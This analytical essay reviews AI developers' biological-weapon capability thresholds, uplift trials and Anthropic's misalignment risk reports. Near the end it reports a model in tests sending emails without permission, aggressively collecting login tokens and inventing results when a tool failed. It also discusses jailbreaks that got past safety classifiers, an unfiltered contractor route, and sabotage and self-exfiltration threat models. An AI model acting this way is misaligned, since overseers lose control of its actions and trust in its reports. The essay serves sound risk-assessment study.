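Some of the agent's low scores were weak evidence that it lacked the ability. During part of SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on the agent's ability.

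OpenAI argued mainly that small gains add up. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and it believed that several recent gains, each of which might look minor in isolation, could together take a model across. If each new model is compared only with the last, every step can look too small to act on. OpenAI addressed this problem well by comparing the agent with the threshold as well as with o3.

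Anthropic had already written its rule into its policy, whereas OpenAI presented the High label as a choice, which a company can decline to make next time. But OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence, and described it in almost the same words.

### What the rule leaves to the safeguards

Acting on a risk that nobody can rule out has the advantage of putting protections in place before any harm occurs or a long trial ends. It also places the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and gains most from releasing it. If the alarm proves false, the developer will have blocked some requests and used some computing power unnecessarily.

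The rule only determines when to add safeguards, and whether the resulting system is acceptable depends on how well they work. In the invented power-grid example, the safeguards at release fail 2% of the time. If the operator assumes that the model has the ability, instead of giving it a 50% chance, the expected rate doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 attacks a year, which is still under the limit of 0.05. Under the same assumption, safeguards that fail 3% of the time would put the rate at 0.06, which is over the limit. A developer would need very good evidence to tell 2% from 3% when attackers keep changing their methods.

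Anthropic did not have evidence of that quality in May 2025 and did not claim to. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. When Anthropic reran a set of single biology requests, the new safeguards blocked all the harmful answers. But people the company had invited to break the classifiers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had identified fixes for these but expected to find more problems, since its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapons.

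The company focused on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards over a whole series of requests. Its experts had advised that making a weapon takes a long time and the attacker would need repeated help. Mowshowitz agrees that long exchanges are riskier, but points out that an attacker stuck at a single step might need only one answer. He also says the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, seems to have been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, the company's own searches had probably made its safeguards look stronger than they were.

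The rule also weakens the incentive to find out whether the model has the ability. In May 2025 Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and said that it might return the model to ASL-2. By September 2026 Anthropic was saying that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the necessary safeguards. This is a sensible use of the company's time, but outsiders learn less about what the model could do without its safeguards. They would need to know that if someone stole the weights, or if another developer released a similarly capable model for anyone to download.

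### From "cannot rule out" to "has"

Anthropic's language became firmer over the following year. Its system card of 1 September 2026 covers one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use with strict safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users only, with looser ones. In the summary, Anthropic judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had written of Mythos 5 only that "we treat the model as having" these capabilities.

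In the body of the September card, however, the company was more hesitant, writing that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold and that its results support the view that this one "may cross" it. The word "has" is therefore best read as a judgement on the balance of evidence. Nobody had demonstrated the ability by watching novices make a weapon, and nobody will, because such a test would be too dangerous.

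The test results had changed less than the wording. Mythos 5.1 passed the 0.80 threshold on both long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87, while Opus 4 had passed it only on the first, scoring 0.83 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because Opus 4 had five attempts. On the virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above the expert average, but models had already beaten the experts on that test before Opus 4. In the DNA design test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

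A looser threshold does not explain the firmer verdict either. The 2026 version leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so it is if anything slightly harder to meet. The models' general ability seems to have changed most. Anthropic had been treating a series of models as if they had crossed the threshold, and each was more capable at scientific work than Opus 4. After enough such models, it becomes strained to keep saying only that crossing the threshold cannot be ruled out.

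Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could help them significantly more than other available help would. That comes close to the ability described in the February 2026 threshold, which Anthropic had since replaced. Anthropic expanded the biological safeguards on both models anyway. The precaution was sound, but the conclusion that neither model had crossed the threshold now gives a poor idea of how worried the company was.

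The firmer wording on known weapons had little practical effect, since Fable 5.1 got the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. But it suggests that a failure of those safeguards would matter more. While the model's ability was in doubt, a gap in the filters might have been harmless because the model could not help much, but if it has the ability, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic believes that they keep the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low, "but still not negligible".

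### Eleven months without the filter

As The Next Web reports, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from the contractors it pays to converse with its models and rate the answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the new safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring that should have caught the failure was also off.

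In 2025 Anthropic described a plan under which established customers could get exemptions from the classifiers. It would first check their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and would keep monitoring them afterward. The contractors had a much broader exemption by accident. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic training.

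Even a small unfiltered route can push the risk over the limit despite a good filter on the main route. Suppose that in the power-grid example the model has the ability and one attempt in twenty comes through a route without safeguards. The average failure rate rises from 2% to 6.9%, and the expected number of attacks rises from 0.04 to about 0.14 a year, nearly three times the limit. Improving the main route's filter could not bring the system back under the limit, because the unfiltered route alone accounts for 0.1 attacks a year.

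To find out whether anyone had misused the real gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested for harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

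This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more troubled that its other safeguards might have similar problems, and wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had found a route around them without a jailbreak.

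The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for models that had been in use for months. Its February 2026 risk report had rated the risk as very low, without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk its models posed in February was low. The models had not changed, but the company had learned that part of the system around them was not working, which no test of the models' abilities could have revealed.

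### Whether the labels cost anything

The companies' system cards also record models making critical errors and passing off invented results as real. This weakens the objection that a precautionary label is an easy gesture, or even a kind of advertising, since a model that might help somebody build a weapon sounds impressive. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) admitted that the company could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

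A better reply is that the labels came with restrictions that customers notice. Fable 5 hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a weaker model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Researchers can apply for access to the less restricted version, but Anthropic has to vet them first. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to make its best general product unusable for drug developers, who can afford to pay for it.

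The burden was smaller in 2025. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing, some wrongly blocked requests, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. OpenAI had ChatGPT agent refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review. The non-profit NTI, in *Risky Business*, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and presented its approach as an example for other developers.

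The objection has more force for security. The maintainer of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that go with the High level. He also considered the standard too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove such a claim. Outsiders can test the filters by sending requests, but they have no comparable way to check how well a company protects the weights.

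## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Anthropic and OpenAI added their safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Some researchers outside the companies argued that models already in use had raised the risk, while others thought the evidence for that was weak. The most direct way to find out is to measure uplift by comparing people who use an AI system with people who have only the internet. So far, trials have found large uplift on tasks done at a computer and little on laboratory work. Most of these trials used models that developers have since replaced.

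### The dispute over models already in use

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the early evidence and concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". They reasoned that a chatbot adds risk only if it gives people more than the internet does. They found four studies of chatbots as planning aids. In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The results alarmed the researchers, but the study had no comparison group with only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant.

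Gathering information is also only an early step in an attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials, equipment and skills, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide could do so. No study had linked better information to success at those later stages.

Most of this holds up, but the verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. Small studies that find no significant effect leave the size of the effect unknown, and Peppin and colleagues themselves complain about the small samples. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies that had an internet group. A better summary would have been that nobody knows yet. The difficulty of the later stages keeps the absolute risk low, but a model that doubles the chance of getting through the planning still doubles the chance of the whole attack succeeding, if the other stages stay as hard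 as they were.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, an American research institute. They think assessors have overrated tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also point to past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. From these cases, they listed the elements of a technical project that a language model can describe in words. They then talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

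The weakest step in this argument is from accurate instructions to a working virus. The evidence is a set of conversations rather than a trial in which novices used the advice in a laboratory. People who know the subject can also ask the right questions and tell when an answer is wrong. The Norwegian case shows that one untrained man could make explosives, but not how many others tried and failed, and growing a virus is quite different.

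The dispute over tacit knowledge has continued. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic laboratory skills, which they say a novice can often learn within weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues, by contrast, that assessors underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages of a weapons programme together. Making progress on this dispute required laboratory trials with novices.

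### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do biology between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

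The trial ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the model. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use, but they could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks.

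Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, at least four of the nine finishers would be in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance.

The AI group did better on narrower measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

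Both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute can find support in this trial. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the team had expected to be hard without a teacher, and this fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project.

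### What the trial rules out

The main result is imprecise because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range.

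The interval makes it unlikely that AI tripled a novice's chances, but AI could have more than doubled them or reduced them by a quarter. For completing all three core tasks, the interval was 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed all three, that implies a completion rate with AI between 4.5% and 15.5%.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how much risk is tolerable. The invented power-grid system causes an expected 0.02 attacks a year at release, and the limit is 0.05. If a model changed the attackers' chance of success by the same factor as in the trial, the rate would be about 0.015 attacks a year at the lower end of the interval for a typical task, which is within the limit, and 0.052 at the upper end, which is over it.

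The P value doesn't show that AI had no effect. By the team's calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result, four finishers against five, is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds. Someone who believed that AI doubles the odds should be less confident after the trial, but not by much.

The result still surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, or 2.25 times as many. That ratio is just inside the trial's interval. The forecasters mainly underestimated how hard the work is. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 finishers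 in the AI group, but there were four. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in his essay for METR that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. This was reasonable, since a novice who nearly always fails is less dangerous, even with a helpful model.

### Trials at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems that required no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six benchmarks, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the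 internet and 22.2% for experts.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large effect, though six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people.

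Two other trials tested people at opposite ends of the range of expertise. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, even four successes against one would not have been significant.

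Anthropic ran the other trial and reported it in 2026 in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans, which were then scored. Plans written with AI earned 0.64 of the available marks on average, against 0.37 for those written with only the internet, a significant difference. But even the best plans were not fully workable.

| Participants | Setting | Internet only | With AI |
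|---|---|---|---|
| 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% |
| 10 novices | Laboratory, pilot | Comparison group | Somewhat better, not significant |
| 57 novices | Computer, up to 13 hours a task | About 5% accuracy | Just over 17% |
| 33 PhD-level biologists | Written plans | 0.37 of full marks | 0.64 of full marks |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against comparing such numbers directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI evaluation measured and what claims that supports. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues showed that AI helps novices answer hard questions, and Anthropic showed that it helps biologists write better plans, but only the two laboratory trials measured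 whether people could carry out laboratory work.

### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

The two larger novice trials both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so access to better models cannot explain the difference in their results. However, Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer trial, and few participants in that trial used it.

Time probably explains some of it. The internet group in the laboratory had up to 156 hours and unlimited attempts, enough to find by searching much of what the AI group got from a chatbot. AI would then make people faster without making many more of them succeed, which is roughly what happened. The one benchmark where AI did not help at the computer fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. (They had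 also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so it is weaker evidence than the others.)

Novices also get less out of a model than its benchmark scores would suggest. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter, or notice that an answer is wrong. On computer-based tasks, models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The AI group and the internet group both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

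Participants in the AI group had some reason to be disappointed, because the advice was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, joining pieces of DNA. Choosing the pieces and a suitable method can be done at a desk, but only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had made the lab work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and went on to use them.

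Sixty people requested materials. If all of them had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that mistakes made on paper caused much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. These findings support Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge but count against their claim about 2024 models, because even the better models of mid-2025 often misled novices on a problem that required no lab work.

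Working scientists seem to see a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The gap may narrow as tests and laboratories change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that older benchmarks, which use images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Robots can also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA using programs written by an OpenAI model. Where such robots are available, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less.

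### A verdict on last year's models

Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The AI group received two new ones, GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. They caution that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from frontier models.

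A finding that AI helps only a little is weak evidence about a model released a year later, since later models are generally more capable. If the trial had found that AI tripled a novice's chances, that result would probably have applied to later models too. The delay therefore makes trials more useful for confirming a danger than for ruling one out.

Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and testing several models in each. Developers would still use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. Finding skilled staff is harder than finding the money, since his trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are there. For periods when decision-makers need evidence constantly, he suggests a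 continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants as new models come out.

Trials at that pace would be a big improvement, but if publication takes another six months, as it did here, the newest results would always be for models tested between six months and a year earlier. Benchmarks would have to cover that gap, although models already beat the experts on most of them. A single trial provides only one point for comparison, but a series could show whether a given rise in benchmark scores goes with more success in the laboratory.

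No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone on a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms, to see how much of it the model could complete. Such a test is easier to repeat for new models than a laboratory trial, but it doesn't involve novices or physical laboratory work.

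### Novices and experts

Both of these laboratory trials tested novices. As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published one with experienced biologists, although they may well be the first people to gain a dangerous ability from AI. An expert who can already do most of a project needs help with only a few steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Experts also ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. If this is right, a trial in which novices begin to succeed would be a late warning, because AI might have made experts dangerous several models earlier.

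The written trials give this argument some support. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. The gain in Anthropic's 2026 trial was larger and statistically significant. A flawed plan is also more useful to someone who can spot and fix its flaws.

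Chan and colleagues expect a more varied pattern, in which experts in the relevant field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. People with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices. The Active Site team found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect of AI, but it could check this for only one task, and all the participants were near-novices.

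The case for studying novices depends on how many of them there are. If about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access, and AI gave 3 million more people even a tenth of the experts' chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks would be 11 times as high, assuming both groups were equally likely to try. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first biological thresholds around people with little training. But the calculation requires AI to help novices a great deal, whereas a small improvement might be enough for an expert.

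Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that Anthropic considered worrying enough to block. These cases show that people with the relevant training already use the models for such work. Five cases are too few to show that experts are the greater threat, and experts' requests are probably easier to recognise as dangerous because they are more specific.

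A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for novel research than for established procedures, and the work would need more careful oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Without them, a developer has to rely on written tests and specialists' opinions to decide whether its model could help an expert team create a novel weapon.

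## Anthropic's published risk verdicts on its own models

Trials with a comparison group can measure how much a model helps people do harm, but not the risk from misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research. A developer has to judge that risk from tests, experience with earlier models and its own sense of what is plausible. Anthropic has published its reasoning about this risk since October 2025, each time with a short verdict, which was "very low" at first and is now "low".

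### What the words mean

| Date | Main models | Verdict on misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

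The first verdict appears in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for a document that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. It is called a risk report because it describes how much risk exists, without arguing that the risk is below a limit set in advance. It therefore gives Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but not the level of risk the company would consider unacceptable.

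None of the verdicts comes with a probability, so one reader could take Anthropic's "very low" to mean 1% and another one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%.

Anthropic is more specific about the harm. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. Suppose one act of sabotage would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 15%. The expected toll is 4 million deaths (1% × 5% × 8 billion people) if "very low" means a 1% chance of such an act, and 400 deaths if it means one in a million.

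The scope of the verdicts has also changed. In February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of sabotage, but its August analysis leaves such mistakes out, as Mowshowitz notes. The April verdict, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, is about "significantly harmful outcomes", while the earlier ones were about catastrophic outcomes. Two verdicts may therefore differ partly because Anthropic was rating different things.

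Anthropic has also used the words loosely. Its February summary called the risk "low" for all four threats it prioritised, although its own table rated three of them "very low". In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 that alignment risk "remains" low, two months before it presented "low" as an increase. The comparisons between models are more informative than the levels, because a reader can use "higher than for previous models" without knowing what "very low" means.

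### The case for "very low"

Bowman and colleagues gave two main reasons for the October verdict. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and they thought it could not reliably carry out a complex sabotage plan without getting caught. Anthropic used similar reasons for Opus 4.6 in February. It also examined eight ways a model could do lasting damage, such as weakening safety research, planting flaws in code, copying itself out of the company and sabotaging government decisions.

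Much of the February case depended on earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for high-stakes work, and would probably have seen warning signs if it had been pursuing hidden goals. Opus 4.6 had similar training and abilities, so it probably had no such goals either. Anthropic noted that this argument won't work for every future model, because it requires a similar model with a good record. In April Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak.

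Anthropic also checked whether its training might reward dangerous goals. It had Opus 4.5 read the training code and score each exercise from 0 to 100 for how much it encouraged a model to seek power or pursue broad aims in the real world. The grading failed to run on a small minority of exercises, and none of the others scored above 18. This is a sensible way to screen many exercises, but Anthropic admitted that it had no precise definition of what it was looking for, so the scores are closer to systematic judgements than to measurements.

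Anthropic's researchers had also tried to train misaligned models deliberately, and found that it took heavy-handed methods to produce one that pursued a hidden goal and did not readily confess it. This is some further evidence that such a model is less likely to arise by accident, although most of the experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

In tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, aggressively collected login tokens and made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic concluded that the model was overeager to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. This explanation fits the examples but is only partly reassuring, because a model that takes forbidden steps to finish a task can do serious harm even without a hidden goal.

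METR endorsed the October verdict while doubting parts of the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) did the same for Opus 4.6, calling several of the supporting claims weak. It gave some weight to the weeks in which people had already used the model without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident are little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, but they are evidence against frequent, serious misbehavior.

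Anthropic corrected its April report three days after publishing it, but did not change the verdict. The original wording could suggest that testers had attacked the whole system that monitors Anthropic's models. The company clarified that they had attacked only one key component.

### The February verdict on automated research

The February report also covered the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research and development. This could upset the balance of power between nations, or speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. Its automated tests could not show this because the model scored near the maximum on most of them, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its staff about their use of the model.

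A METR review published in May found the evidence in this part of the report inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the way Anthropic framed the survey could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

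METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This made little difference to the statistics. If all 16 people had said no and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of their colleagues might still have said yes, by the usual 95% standard. With 15 answers, the figure is 18%. The error matters more as a sign that nobody had carefully checked a central piece of evidence, a survey of only 16 people.

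A more serious objection is that Anthropic's question was too narrow. AI might greatly speed up research long before it can do all of it, and METR thought Anthropic's argument missed this possibility. The survey was probably better evidence about full automation than about partial speed-up. The 16 respondents, who had worked with Opus 4.6, would probably have noticed if it could do everything that Anthropic's researchers do, but if it had made them 50% faster, they could easily have misjudged the size of the effect, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

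METR wrote that, with only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict. Evidence that had appeared since the model's release led it to accept that the risk was very low. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence here, because many people were trying to automate research with the model and anyone who succeeded would have had good reason to say so. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence against sabotage, which a model would be trying to hide.

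The February verdict was therefore correct, but Anthropic had not supported it when it had to decide what to do with the model, and the better evidence came later. A company that keeps a method because it was right once has no reason to expect it to be right again. A survey can also become less accurate over time, as staff come to rely on a model and lose track of how long their work would take without it.

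Outside evaluators also no longer have hard enough tests. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. It also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher alongside its own tests. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but said it was uncertain. When its tests are too easy to measure a model's limits, an outside evaluator has to ask the developer's staff, much as Anthropic did in February.

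By the autumn, METR had far more access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so it was again less confident than Anthropic about an important step in the argument.

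METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The wording Anthropic adopted in July requires, among other things, that the rate of progress double, and METR's estimate does not rule that out. Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed under the rule it used for Claude Opus 4 and weapons. However, the July wording also requires that progress seem likely to speed up further, which is harder to judge from a single estimate.

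Readers cannot settle this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This worry is reasonable, since a description of how to speed up AI research is useful for doing so. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often allows several interpretations.

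### The August argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on 15 July. Its discussion of misalignment is mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, which is somewhat more capable. Staff used both heavily, but the company had no plans to release Model 2, as Axios reported.

The argument is more explicit than the earlier ones. Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic wants the model to follow. Misalignment may be known or unknown, and unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow ones. Anthropic breaks the risk from each form into the probability that it exists, the harm it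 would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

Eight claims fill in these quantities.

| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | Tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour, and judgement about how harmful it could be |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, judgement about training, and tests |
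| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience and judgement |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Tests of monitoring, and judgement about how a model would behave |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to do so for unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the threat well enough | Judgement |
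| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it is and who would want it |

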